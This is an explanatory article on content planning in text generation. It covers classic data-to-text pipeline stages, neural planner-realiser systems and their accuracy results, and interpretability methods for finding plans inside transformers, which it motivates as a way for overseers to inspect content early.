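# Content planning inside large language models and its use for oversight

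## The stages of text generation and how a language model writes

Natural language generation is the field of computing concerned with programs that write text. Most of its older programs were data-to-text systems, which turn structured data (a table of temperatures, a hospital monitor's readings, the statistics of a football match) into a report. Their designers divided the work into successive stages for choosing the content, ordering it and putting it into words, and some programs stored the early decisions as an explicit content plan. A large language model is not designed with these stages. Its developers train it to predict the next piece of a text, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. Researchers now ask whether comparable stages still arise inside the model, and how to detect them.

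An overseer, meaning a person or program that checks what a model produces, normally sees content only after the model has written it. An overseer that sees the content earlier can still stop it or change it. This is easy with an old data-to-text system, because the overseer can open the plan, delete an item, and run the remaining stages. It is unclear at the outset whether a language model has a plan at all.

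### From data to text

*Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (Gatt and Krahmer, 2018) describes six tasks that recur in data-to-text systems. Content determination selects the information, and document structuring orders and groups it. Aggregation determines which pieces share a sentence, lexicalisation selects the words, and referring expression generation determines how to refer to each thing (by name, description or pronoun). Surface realisation then produces grammatical sentences. Many systems handle aggregation, lexicalisation and referring expression generation in one module, called the microplanner.

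A weekend weather forecast is a small example of text generation. The input is a table of hourly figures for rain, cloud, temperature, wind, humidity and pressure on Saturday and Sunday. Each stage below uses the output of the stage above it as its input.

| Stage | What it passes on |
|---|---|
| Content determination | Four facts in no order: rain (Saturday); sun (Sunday); high of 10 °C (Saturday); high of 15 °C (Sunday) |
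| Document structuring | Group 1: rain (Saturday), high of 10 °C (Saturday). Group 2: sun (Sunday), high of 15 °C (Sunday) |
| Aggregation | One sentence for each group |
| Lexicalisation | "wet" for rain, "sunny" for sun, "a high of" for the maximum temperature |
| Referring expressions | Each day by its name, once per sentence |
| Surface realisation | Saturday will be wet, with a high of 10 °C. Sunday will be sunny, with a high of 15 °C. |

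The first step removes most of the table. It drops wind, humidity and pressure, and reduces each day's 24 hourly temperatures to a single maximum. The right selection depends on the reader, since a sailor would want the wind first. The remaining facts, known in the field as messages, are entries in a formal notation and have not yet been put into language.

Even in this small example, document structuring involves a choice among 192 candidate plans, because four facts have 24 possible orders and each order can be split into groups in eight ways. One plan puts the weather for both days first and the temperatures after. The plan in the table goes day by day, which makes aggregation easy because the two facts in each group concern the same day. The realiser supplies the grammar, which here means the future tense, word order and punctuation.

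An overseer would want to know how much of the final content is already visible in the document plan. Reiter (1996), in *Building Natural Language Generation Systems*, observed that operations such as merging sentences and inserting pronouns make the text more fluent without changing the information it conveys. If this were true of every later step, approving the plan would mean approving everything the text conveys, but it is less true of word choice. Gatt and Krahmer point out that in weather forecasting, the time stamp 00:00 can be expressed as "late evening", "midnight" or "evening", and that professional forecasters vary a good deal in what they write. A lexicaliser that rendered 15 °C as "pleasantly mild" would add a judgement that was not in the plan.

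### The one-way pipeline

Designers could have connected these stages in many ways. In 1994, Ehud Reiter's paper *Has a Consensus NL Generation Architecture Appeared, and is it Psycholinguistically Plausible?* compared five systems that different groups had built for practical use: FUF at Columbia University, IDAS at Edinburgh, JOYCE at Odyssey Research Associates, PENMAN at the Information Sciences Institute and SPOKESMAN at BBN. Although their builders started from quite different theories of grammar, all five systems used a similar set of modules in a one-way pipeline, in which each module takes its input from the one before it and cannot send anything back.

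In places the builders had gone against their own theories. PENMAN was based on the work of systemic linguists, who argued for choosing words and syntax together, yet it seems to have fixed the content words first, as far as Reiter could tell from its published examples. The five cases are not fully independent, because PENMAN and IDAS, which Reiter helped to build, used variants of the same intermediate language. All five systems also generated English, most of it technical.

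Reiter's explanation was that one-way pipelines take less engineering work. A one-way pipeline of *N* modules has *N* − 1 interfaces to build and debug. Two-way connections between neighbours double that number, and a design with every module connected to every other in both directions has *N*(*N* − 1). For five modules, the counts are 4, 8 and 20.

Reiter also asked whether the design was psychologically plausible, and concluded that it partly was. His support came from reports of brain damage. Some patients speak in correct sentences that do not form a coherent whole. Others can tell a story but without sentence structure, and others are coherent and grammatical but have lost most of their vocabulary. These selective losses suggest that language production has separate components. But speakers also notice and repair their own errors, which requires some feedback and so counts against a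 strict pipeline. Reiter thought a few loops back to the first planner might be enough to account for this. He also found it implausible that speakers settle the content of a whole paragraph before saying its first sentence. He presented all of this as suggestive.

A larger survey, *A Reference Architecture for Natural Language Generation Systems* (Mellish, Scott and colleagues, 2006), qualified the finding. It examined 19 applied systems and could describe nearly all of them as pipelines with a document plan near the start. But the systems differed in which module performed which task, and most tasks could occur in any module. Lexicalisation often happened in two separate phases, and most systems divided the text into sentences and paragraphs during document planning, whereas the textbook model assigns that step to the microplanner. The six-step order therefore simplifies what real systems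 do. A language model that chose some words before ordering its points would be doing something that hand-built systems had already done.

### What a strict order gets wrong

Critics of the pipeline argued that an early module makes choices that a later module cannot carry out. Danlos (1984), in *Conceptual and Linguistic Decisions in Generation*, examined one narrow case, a report that one person shot another, who died. The text uses one verb for the act ("shoot") and one for the result ("kill"), in either order. It can have one sentence or two, and each verb can be active, passive with the agent named, or passive without the agent. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, of which Danlos judged only 15 acceptable. A system that made these choices independently would produce an awkward text more than half the time.

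Word choice interacts with the other decisions. "Assassinate" is awkward after a description of the act, as in "John shot the Pope in the head, assassinating him", although Danlos allowed that adding "thereby" and a phrase about the manner would make the sentence acceptable. A system therefore can't choose the word and the act-then-result order independently, because either choice rules out the other. Danlos found no general rule for which decision should take priority. Her solution was to store the 15 workable patterns whole and select one of them, so that order, sentence division and syntax are chosen together with the verb.

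The weekend forecast has the same kind of problem when space is limited. The finished text is 87 characters long, so fitting it on an 80-character display would require dropping a fact or shortening the wording. But content determination chose the facts before the text was written, when its length was still unknown. Reiter (2000), in *Pipelines and Size Constraints*, measured this problem in STOP, a system that wrote personalised leaflets for smokers who wanted to quit. Each leaflet had to fit on four small pages and carry as much information as possible. A trimmer component estimated the length from the document plan and kept deleting the least important message until the estimate fitted. The estimates were never fully reliable. In one leaflet, changing four words from italic to bold would have pushed a whole section onto the next page.

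Reiter ran variants of STOP on 1,000 questionnaires and compared the settings that never exceeded the length limit. Using a single plan produced an average of 320 words on the two inside pages. Generating leaflets from four alternative plans and keeping the fullest one that fitted raised the average to 380. A version that measured the finished document and then added or removed messages reached 385, but took 9.8 seconds per leaflet, compared with 2.2 for the single plan. STOP's trimmer automatically edited content before the text existed, as an overseer would like to do. Its failures were in controlling length, which only the wording and layout determine. A reviewer of plans would have the same difficulty with properties such as tone or innuendo.

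Going back to revise is one of several alternatives that Gatt and Krahmer describe. In interactive designs, a later module helps complete an earlier module's unfinished output. In blackboard designs, all modules work on one shared data structure and act whenever they can contribute. Other researchers merged stages. SPUD, the system that Stone, Doran and colleagues (2001) present in *Microplanning with Communicative Intentions*, keeps one provisional sentence and searches for additions to it. Each addition extends the syntax, the meaning and the links to the context at once, so the same search handles word choice, reference and aggregation. SPUD replaces only the microplanner, and a separate content planner still runs before it.

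Neural networks merged the steps further. In end-to-end generation, a single trained network maps data directly to text, and van Miltenburg and Lin (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, describe all the steps as implicitly handled by the same model. Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Neural data-to-text generation*, still got better texts from neural systems with explicit steps than from end-to-end ones. The phrase "implicitly handled" describes what the network accomplishes and leaves open whether anything inside it corresponds to a step.

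### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and the way a transformer works limits where a plan could be. The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and processes them in a stack of layers. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) studies a picture-naming system whose language model, Vicuna-13B, has 40 layers and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens.

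Suppose the prompt contains the weather table and a request for a forecast. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that position. Every layer reads the stream and adds something to it, in two moves. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, weighted by how relevant each one is to the current position. A small feed-forward network (the MLP) then works on the current position alone. If *h*(ℓ, *t*) stands for the stream at position *t* after layer ℓ, and one leaves out some rescaling, the next layer computes:

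```
r         = h(ℓ, t) + Attention( h(ℓ, 1), ..., h(ℓ, t) )
h(ℓ+1, t) = r + MLP(r)
```

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, perhaps "Saturday", appends it to the text, and runs the layers again for the next token. The numbers the network computes inside its layers during this process are its activations.

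A language model carries over only the text so far and the activations at earlier positions, which attention can read, from one token to the next. The text determines those activations, so running the same model on the same tokens reproduces them, apart from rounding differences. A plan inside a transformer would therefore be a result that the model computes at one position and reads again at later ones. Alternatively, the model may store no plan and work out anew at each token where the text is heading.

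Attention at each position covers only that position and earlier ones. Layer 31 uses what those positions held after layer 30, so a result that first appears at layer 30 while the model processes "Saturday" can influence the next position only from layer 31 upward. The early layers at later positions can use a decision that forms late in the stack only if it affects the token the model emits, which becomes input at the bottom of the stack.

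The old pipeline ran each stage once for the whole text, so there was only one axis to search. A transformer runs all its layers for every token, so "content before wording" could mean two things. Early layers could settle the content and late layers the words within a single pass, or the model could settle the content at one position, such as the end of the prompt, and find the words at later positions. The search therefore has two axes, depth and position. A 40-layer model working on 100 tokens of prompt and forecast produces 4,000 residual-stream vectors to examine, one after each layer at each position.

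Which layers carry information about later tokens can depend on the position in the text. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) tested how well activations predicted upcoming tokens as two models generated random samples separated by commas. At the commas, activations carried information about later samples from the early layers on. At the samples, early and middle layers reflected the current token, and only later layers carried information about later samples. Probing only one position would therefore have been misleading about what the layers encode. Predictions were much weaker for tokens further ahead. These results show that activations predicted later tokens, but not that the models used this information.

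### Three meanings of "recovering" a stage

When researchers say they have found a pipeline stage inside a language model, this can mean that the stage's information is present early, that the model uses that information, or that the stages are distinct and run in order. The evidence differs for each of these claims.

Presence is the easiest to show. A researcher trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict some feature of the coming text from the activations. In the forecast example, the rain and the temperatures are already in the prompt, so finding them in the activations shows only that the model has processed its input. Finding a decision about the text would be more informative, such as a decision to mention rain and leave out wind, or to put Saturday first. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls such information a planning-compatible representation and treats it as weak evidence. A probe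 may detect information that the model never uses, but it could still give an overseer early warning if it predicts well.

To show that a model uses the information in an activation, a researcher has to change the activation and see what happens. Activation patching replaces it with one from another run and checks whether the output changes. If an activation from a Sunday-first run makes the model begin with Sunday, the activation carried the order and the model used it. *Where's the Plan?* reserves the term "planning site" for places that pass such a test, and reports that strong planning-compatible representations do not in general imply planning sites. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an internal representation counts as latent planning only if it causes a particular later word or idea and also shapes the words in between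 so that they lead up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls these two conditions forward planning and backward planning. Evidence of use matters for editing a plan inside the model, because changing an activation the model doesn't use would not change the text.

Neither kind of result alone establishes whether a model writes in distinct, ordered stages. The model would have to be able to change the order of its points while keeping the same selection, and it would have to select the points before ordering them and order them before choosing words. A model could hold usable information about selection, order and wording without working in stages, for instance if it chose among whole patterns, as Danlos recommended. An overseer would then have no moment at which the content was complete and the wording still undecided.

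The stages of human speech may not be the right ones to look for in a language model. Models of human speech separate choosing a word from retrieving its form, and *Before the Word* (2026) notes that a language model has no counterpart to the second step. Similar output is also poor evidence of similar stages. Yang and colleagues added random noise to the weights of their picture-naming model and compared its answers with those of 88 people who had aphasia, a language disorder, after a stroke. The damaged model produced every category of response that the patients did, including two kinds of error that the researchers attribute to trouble assembling the sounds of a word, although the model has no component that assembles sounds. The mismatch appeared only when the researchers compared responses to each picture. For six of the eight categories, the pictures that drew a given response from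 the model tended to draw it from the patients as well (correlations of 0.32 to 0.50), but there was no significant relation for the two sound-related categories.

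## Data-to-text systems that write a plan first

The first neural systems for data-to-text generation had no separate plan, and they made mistakes that rule-based systems had mostly avoided. They left out facts in the input and stated things the input did not support, an error known as hallucination. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups responded by bringing back a planning stage. In their designs, a planner produces a content plan and a realiser turns it into text. The realiser usually chooses the words as well, which was not part of surface realisation in the older sense.

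These plans are readable, so researchers could test what a plan contributes by swapping it for another, or removing the planner, and measuring how the text changed.

### One plan instead of all of them

Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2018), in *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning*, express the design as a probability. If *r* is the input data, *z* a plan and *y* the finished text, then

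```
p(y | r) = Σ_z  p(z | r) · p(y | r, z)
```

The first factor is the planner's probability of a plan for these data, and the second is the realiser's probability of a text once the plan is fixed. The sum runs over all possible plans because more than one might lead to the same text.

In practice the system never computes this sum. It looks for the most probable plan, and then for the most probable text given that plan:

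```
ẑ = argmax_z  p(z | r)
ŷ = argmax_y  p(y | r, ẑ)
```

An exact sum would require the realiser to score every candidate text under every plan, and there are too many plans for that. The four facts of the weekend forecast allowed 192 plans. *Step-by-Step* (Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan, 2019) uses a richer notation that also records the direction in which the text expresses each relation. With this notation, one set of four facts has 1,295 possible plans and one set of five has 9,460. The basketball tables that Puduppully and colleagues used have 628 records on average, and there are more than 10^55 ways to pick 20 of those in order.

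If the realiser follows its plans closely, training on one plan per text loses little compared with summing over all possible plans. For example, a text that mentions Saturday's rain, then Saturday's temperature, then Sunday's weather fits only one order of facts, so almost every other term in the sum is close to zero. Researchers can therefore extract a single plan from each human-written text, train the planner to predict it, and train the realiser to reproduce the text from it.

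During generation, the most probable plan does not always lead to the most probable text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the day-by-day plan has probability 0.4 and its best wording 0.1, while the plan that puts all the weather first has probability 0.3 and its best wording 0.5. The system commits to the day-by-day plan and ends with a combined probability of 0.04, although the other plan would have given 0.15. Still, committing to one plan is fast and leaves a plan that a person can read. A system that summed over plans would have no single plan for an overseer to approve.

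### Facts arranged into sentence trees

Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan worked with WebNLG, a collection of small sets of facts paired with human-written descriptions. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (John, employer, IBM), and each set has up to seven facts. The generated text must express every fact in its set and add nothing, so the task involves no content determination and the plan covers only the order and grouping of the facts.

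The plan is a sequence of trees, one per sentence. Entities are the nodes and relations are the branches, each marked with a direction ("manages" or "is managed by"). In the tree for "John lives in London, the capital of England, and works as a bartender", John is the root. One branch leads to London and on to England, and another leads to the job. Reading the tree from the top gives the order in which the sentence mentions the entities.

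WebNLG contains no plans, so for each human text the researchers searched for a plan with the same sentence divisions and the same order of entities. They found one for 76% of the texts. Their planner, which is not a neural network, lists every possible plan for a new input and ranks them using frequencies from the recovered plans, such as how often writers reverse a given relation (68% of the time for "manager") or how often they divide seven facts among sentences in a particular way. Every plan on the list contains each fact exactly once, so even a clumsy plan can't omit or invent a fact.

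The realiser is an ordinary machine-translation network that receives one sentence plan at a time, without the original data or the neighbouring sentences. This simplifies its task but makes the style somewhat worse. In one output, three sentences in a row begin with "William Anders" because the system cannot produce "he".

One of the researchers checked the texts for 139 inputs by hand, without knowing which system had produced each text. The baseline was a strong end-to-end network that the group had built. *Improving Quality and Efficiency in Plan-based Neural Data-to-Text Generation* (Moryossef, Dagan and Goldberg, 2019), a follow-up by the same group, added two more versions. Each row below covers 440 input facts.

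| System | Expressed correctly | Omitted | Wrong | Repeated or invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end network | 360 | 41 | 39 | 29 |
| Planner and realiser | 417 | 6 | 17 | 3 |
| The same, with an output check | 426 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Fast neural planner, with an output check | 405 | 2 | 30 | 4 |

The plan cut omissions by 85% and the number of repeated or invented facts by 90%. Crowdworkers found the texts about as fluent as the end-to-end ones. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human reference texts, was 47.4 with the plan and 46.5 without it, so a comparison based on BLEU alone would have missed most of the benefit.

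The output check is possible only because there is a plan. The program compares the order of entities in each finished sentence with the order in its sentence plan. If they differ, it tries the realiser's next-best sentences, and if none of the top five matches, it moves on to another plan. The check covers only the entities, not the facts stated about them, which may be why it missed 14 wrong facts.

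The realiser was more reliable at following the planned order than at including every entity. With the top-ranked plans, whenever a sentence mentioned all the entities in its plan, it mentioned them in the planned order. The realiser included all the entities for 98.9% of sentence plans in subject areas it had seen in training, but for only 66.7% in new ones. It did worse with lower-ranked plans.

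Listing every plan took an average of 250 seconds for seven facts. The follow-up's neural planner builds one plan step by step in 0.0025 seconds, but the number of wrong facts rose from 14 to 30. Both planners guarantee that every fact appears in the plan, so the most likely explanation is that the fast planner more often chose an arrangement that the realiser handled badly.

### Selecting records from a basketball table

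A basketball report mentions only a small part of the game's statistics, so the planner has to choose which ones to include as well as order them. Puduppully, Dong and Lapata used RotoWire, a dataset of NBA box scores with journalists' summaries of about 337 words. Their plan is a list of pointers to records in the table. One plan lists the visiting team's name and its 105 points, then the home team's name and its 99, and later individual players.

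An information extraction program produced the training plans from the journalists' summaries. It found pairs, such as a player and a number, and identified the record each pair referred to. It was 94% accurate and found about 80% of the relations it could have found, so the "gold" plans are an imperfect record of what the journalists selected.

The planner works in two steps. The first is a content selection gate, which adjusts each record in light of the others, since a player who scored heavily is likely to have his rebounds mentioned too. If **r**ⱼ is the vector for record *j*, and **c**ⱼ is a weighted sum of the other records' vectors, then

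```
g_j  = sigmoid( W_g [ r_j ; c_j ] )
r'_j = g_j ⊙ r_j
```

The sigmoid squeezes each component of **g**ⱼ to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors component by component. The gate can turn a record down, but it doesn't remove it. The choice itself falls to a pointer network, which at each step assigns a probability to every record given the records already picked:

```
p(z_k = r_j | z_1 ... z_(k-1), r)  ∝  exp( h_kᵀ W_c r'_j )
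```

Here **h**ₖ summarises the plan so far. The realiser then takes only the records in the plan as input, and can copy their values into the text. The rest of the table affects it only through the gate's adjustments.

On the development data, 87.5% of the statements the extraction program found in the planned summaries matched the table, compared with 75.1% for the end-to-end network. The planned summaries contained 51% of the facts the journalist had chosen, compared with 33% for the end-to-end network. The score for order rose only from 15.0 to 18.6 out of 100. The gain in accuracy looked smaller when crowdworkers checked individual sentences. They found 0.90 contradictions per sentence in the planned summaries, 1.09 in those from the best earlier neural system, and 0.28 in the journalists' summaries.

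### Plans made of paragraphs

A plan that lists single records becomes unwieldy for a long report. Puduppully and Lapata (2021), in *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning*, made the paragraph the unit of the plan and added a baseball dataset with summaries averaging 542 words. A macro plan is a sequence of paragraph plans, each naming the players, teams or innings its paragraph covers. It might specify one paragraph on the winning pitcher, one on four batters, and one on the fourth and fifth innings.

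The researchers derived these plans from the human-written summaries by matching names and innings. "In the fourth" does not always refer to an inning, so they gave the preceding text to GPT-2, an early language model, and checked whether "inning" was among its ten most likely next words. To generate a summary, the program lists candidate paragraph plans, each covering one player, team or event, or a pair of these, and a pointer network selects and orders them. The researchers trained the planner and the realiser as independent models.

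The realiser's only input is the macro plan, but the system first expands each name in the plan into that player's full statistics. Part of the content determination therefore happens after planning. An overseer who approved a macro plan would know that the report has a paragraph about a certain pitcher, but not which of his statistics it gives.

On RotoWire, 97.6% of the statements extracted from the planning system's output matched the table. A version without a planner, which received the statistics of the teams and the four best players in a fixed order, reached 81.3%. In baseball the gap was much narrower, at 94.4% with planning and 92.7% without, and planning did not improve the order of the content. Crowdworkers counted an average of 0.27 contradicted facts in the basketball sentences they checked and 0.25 in the baseball ones, compared with 0.91 and 0.72 for an end-to-end network.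 They were told to ignore claims that the statistics neither supported nor contradicted, so these counts leave out any inventions of that kind.

### Rewarding the realiser for following the plan

*Plan-then-Generate* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2021) presents PlanGen, which starts from networks already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. Its plan is an ordered list of labels, such as Name → Role → Year → Title for a table about a film role. The researchers made training plans by finding each table value in the human-written text and noting its label. The planner gives each label a position in the list or leaves it out. A user can also write the list by hand.

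Unlike the earlier realisers, this one receives the complete input as well as the plan, so nothing in the design prevents it from mentioning a fact that the plan leaves out. Su and colleagues addressed this with a reward. After 10,000 ordinary training steps, they spent 5,000 more in which the realiser also produced texts of its own and received a score for each:

```
reward = BLEU(reference text, new text) + BLEU(requested plan, plan extracted from new text)
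```

The second term rises when the labels recovered from the new text match the plan in content and order. With plans taken from the human texts, this training raised the match between plan and output from 75.6 to 80.3.

The plan's effect on accuracy was smaller than in the earlier systems. On ToTTo, a set of Wikipedia tables, the rewarded model scored 57.3 without a plan and 58.3 with a predicted one on PARENT, which measures a text's overlap with both its table and the reference. Human graders gave PlanGen 1.79 out of 2 for faithfulness to the table, compared with 1.70 for T5-3B, which has twenty times as many parameters and uses no plan. When the researchers shuffled the plans, faithfulness stayed at 1.78, but the score for following the plan fell from 1.74 to 1.55. One shuffled plan produced a sentence in which the Colonials defeated Texas Western "by George Washington Colonials".

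On WebNLG, most of the improvement in new subject areas came from the general language training that T5 and PlanGen share, which suggests why plans had come to matter less. In these areas, the sentence-tree system of Moryossef and colleagues had a BLEU score of 38.2, while T5 scored 52.8 with no plan and PlanGen scored 54.5.

### A pipeline and an end-to-end network compared

All of these comparisons changed the network or its input along with the planning. Castro Ferreira and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They used the same two kinds of network, GRUs (which read tokens one at a time) and transformers, to build both a neural pipeline and an end-to-end system. The pipeline orders the triples, divides them among sentences, produces a template with gaps for the entities, and fills the gaps with names or pronouns. Rules then set the final form of verbs and articles. Each learned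 step was trained on its own examples from an edition of WebNLG annotated with the intermediate stages.

Ten of the 15 subject areas in the test data had appeared in training, and five were new. Besides BLEU, the researchers used METEOR, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts synonyms as matches. They also asked 35 people to rate texts from 1 to 7 for fluency and for how clearly they expressed the data. Each cell gives the score for familiar subjects, then for new ones.

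| System | BLEU | METEOR | Fluency | Expresses the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU pipeline | 55.8 / 38.6 | 0.42 / 0.22 | 5.51 / 4.91 | 5.48 / 4.67 |
| GRU end-to-end | 57.2 / 6.3 | 0.41 / 0.09 | 5.40 / 3.45 | 5.21 / 3.03 |
| Transformer pipeline | 56.4 / 38.9 | 0.41 / 0.21 | 5.53 / 4.05 | 5.49 / 3.64 |
| Transformer end-to-end | 50.8 / 5.9 | 0.39 / 0.09 | 5.38 / 4.32 | 5.15 / 3.81 |
| Human-written texts | – | – | 5.82 / 5.63 | 5.80 / 5.63 |

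The pipeline and end-to-end designs score similarly on familiar subjects, where the end-to-end GRU has the best BLEU score. On new subjects, the end-to-end scores fall sharply. Castro Ferreira and colleagues concluded that pipelines generalise better, but the human ratings support this only for the GRU. Raters slightly preferred the end-to-end transformer to the transformer pipeline on new subjects, and the two did not differ significantly overall.

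The difference was clearer when two of the researchers read 75 texts from each system without knowing which system wrote each one. The GRU and transformer pipelines included every input fact in 67% and 68% of their texts, compared with 47% and 39% for the end-to-end versions. The pipelines added content that was not in the input in 1% and 8% of their texts, compared with 41% and 53% for the end-to-end versions. Given four facts about the singer Ace Wilder, both pipelines produced a short sentence saying that she was a songwriter born in Sweden, which was true but left out two facts. The end-to-end transformer produced a sentence about the birth and death of a test pilot.

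Part of the pipeline's advantage may come from its training examples, which included annotated orders, sentence divisions and templates that the end-to-end networks never received. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of having stages from the benefit of extra supervision. A rule-based pipeline called UPF-FORGe kept to the input better than any of the neural systems. It expressed every input fact in 91% of its texts and never added a fact, though its builders had written rules for all 15 subject areas.

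### When the plan is wrong

The standard objection to a pipeline is that mistakes in one stage carry over to the next. Castro Ferreira and colleagues were able to trace this in the GRU pipeline. Of the 75 inputs, 77% still had all their facts after the ordering step, 73% after the division into sentences, and 67% in the final text. Unless a later step restored something, about 70% of the incomplete texts had already lost a fact in the first step.

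The planning steps also did worst on new subjects. The GRU chose an acceptable order for 56% of inputs on familiar subjects but only 10% of those on new ones, where a random order was acceptable 35% of the time. Learned planners do not all have this weakness. PlanGen's planner, which predicts positions in a list instead of generating the names of relations, matched a human plan for 70% of inputs on new subjects.

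Another way to estimate how much planning errors matter is to give the realiser a plan taken from the journalist's own text. When Puduppully, Dong and Lapata did this, the share of the journalist's facts that reached the generated summary rose from 51% to 86%, and BLEU rose from 16.2 to 24.1. These gains overstate the problem, because the scores reward matching the journalist's choices, which the plan already contains, and a different selection might have made an equally good report. The plan did little to improve accuracy, as the share of statements that matched the table rose only from 87.5% to 89.2%.

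False statements arose mostly during realisation, when a system turns its plan into text. In one baseball report from Puduppully and Lapata's system, the plan covered the right inning, but the text wrongly named the pitcher from the following play. A basketball report gave one team's three-point percentage as 30, the other team's figure, instead of 24. A reviewer who read only the plans would have missed both errors.

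The objection is correct, but on these data it does not outweigh the gains. The pipelines lost facts through bad plans, but the end-to-end networks, which had no plans, lost more. A program can also compare a plan with the data before the text is written and send the plan back if it omits facts. The planners of Moryossef and colleagues make such omissions impossible.

### Planning with large language models

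By 2022, planning was one of several remedies for hallucination. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis, 2024) covers 90 papers from 2017 to 2022 and lists pipelines and planning alongside re-ranking outputs, cleaning data and changing training. Since then, the usual method has become to give a large language model the data in a prompt and ask for the text.

Haussmann (2025), in *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation*, tested a version of mT5 with and without a plan. The plan was a short list of answers, each paired with a question about the table, such as "6.8" with a question about how many children a group of women would like. The model learned to write this list and then a sentence based on both the list and the table. The tables came with descriptions in several languages, many of them African.

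In English, a learned measure of whether the text is faithful to the table rose from 0.513 to 0.523. Haussmann considers this gain significant because the scores span a narrow range, but it is small, and the study had no human evaluation of the outputs. With all the languages together, the score fell from 0.552 to 0.542, even when the plans were translated into the target language. Haussmann attributes the drop to errors in the translated plans and the model's weak reliance on the plans it wrote. The English comparison used only the smaller of the two versions tested and just 902 training examples, so the result is weak evidence about current large models.

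Current models have mostly been tested without plans. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) compared prompted models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemma 4, with a fine-tuned T5 on WebNLG and a similar dataset. They turned off the prompted models' written reasoning or set it to the minimum, so these models had little or no room to draft a plan first. According to automatic judges, the prompted models omitted and contradicted fewer facts than T5, and T5's errors grew faster as the number of facts increased.

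The human evaluation was less favourable. Annotators labelled 220 texts, two for each of 110 inputs, and found faithfulness problems in a similar share of the fine-tuned and the prompted outputs. The fine-tuned model corrupted or omitted facts, while the prompted model added unsupported details, which the automatic judges did not detect.

The earlier planners reduced omission more than any other error, and prompted models now omit less even without a plan. This is not very surprising on WebNLG, where the text must express every input fact. The input already lists the content, so a plan can add only order and grouping. Such a plan would not obviously prevent elaboration either, because elaboration arises when the model chooses the wording.

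Some recent work controls accuracy at stages other than planning. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) prompts the model to write the sentence in one step, with strict instructions to include every fact and infer nothing. *XQDT* (2026) includes a prompt for correcting the finished text, which gives the model a verifier's feedback and the source facts and instructs it to make the smallest local change that corrects each error. A check at that stage can catch a misleading word that would not have appeared in a plan.

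Written plans clearly improved accuracy for the neural networks of 2018 and 2019. With pretrained models such as PlanGen's, the gain shrank to about one point on an automatic metric. There is no good evidence on whether plans improve accuracy for current large models, because Haussmann's models were small and Priyanka and colleagues did not test a planning condition. Control is now the better-supported reason to use a plan, because someone can set the order of a text, or remove an item, before the model writes it.

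This control can lead to omissions when the requested order is unnatural. *SPOR* (2024) describes training the 2023 language model Llama-2-13b to keep its output in the same order as its input. On WebNLG, the trained model sometimes dropped facts when the input order was awkward, apparently because it used complex grammar to join facts that did not belong together. On a dataset with simpler sentences, the same training made the model's accuracy depend less on input order.

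The case for planning is probably stronger when the model must decide what to say. *EpiNarrate* (2026) describes a system that writes accounts of epidemic projections, where the number of possible comparisons is very large. A model that chooses its own comparisons from a long table can produce false or mismatched ones, such as comparing one scenario's peak with another's total. EpiNarrate therefore generates facts using a grammar that permits only valid kinds of comparison, and selects the interesting ones before writing any prose.

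## Telling a plan from a predictable continuation

Researchers have to infer a language model's plan from its activations, and they can easily get this wrong because so much of any text is predictable. After "Madison Square Garden is located in New", the next word is almost certainly "York", so finding "York" in the activations at the word "in" would reveal little about planning. It is harder to find cases where the model has already selected a later word and that selection influences the words it writes before it.

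### Tools for reading and changing activations

A linear probe takes the residual-stream vector *h* at one layer and position and estimates a probability for each possible later word:

```
p = softmax( W h + b )
```

The softmax turns scores into probabilities. Training sets *W* and *b* and leaves the language model unchanged. A probe this simple can't do much computation, but it can learn which words are common, so its accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. When *Where's the Plan?* trained probes on ordinary text, accuracy fell with distance, and eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing from word frequency. It would therefore be notable if a probe beat that baseline eight tokens ahead in verse, although attention may have copied the information to that position without any later computation using it.

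Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run, which might change the output simply by damaging the computation. To check for this, *Where's the Plan?* repeated its patches with a vector of zeros and with an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Both produced the target rhyme at rates near zero. A harder problem is that a patch transfers everything in the replacement activation. If two poems differ in topic and metre as well as rhyme, any of these differences could explain a new ending. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, therefore used pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word before the patched line break, so any difference the patch introduced came from that word.

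Steering adds a vector to an activation instead of replacing it. One common recipe takes the difference between two averages:

```
v  = (average of h over prompts of kind B) − (average of h over prompts of kind A)
h' = h + m · v
```

Kind A might be opening lines that end in "-ing" and kind B lines that end in "-ight". If the added vector makes the next line end in "light" instead of "sing", something in that activation affects the rhyme. Averaging over many lines cancels much of what is specific to each one, such as its subject. *What's the plan?* used 85 lines per rhyme family, set *m* to 1.5 and added the vector at a single token.

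With all of these methods, the researcher has to suspect in advance what the plan is about. Transcoders remove that requirement. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to imitate one of the model's MLPs by way of a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any given input:

```
z          = f( W_enc h + b_enc )
MLP output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec
```

Here *h* is the input to the MLP. Each entry of *z* is a feature, and ideally each responds to one concept. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words that its column of *W*_dec makes more likely. A program then links the active features into a circuit, a graph in which each edge shows how much one feature directly raises another.

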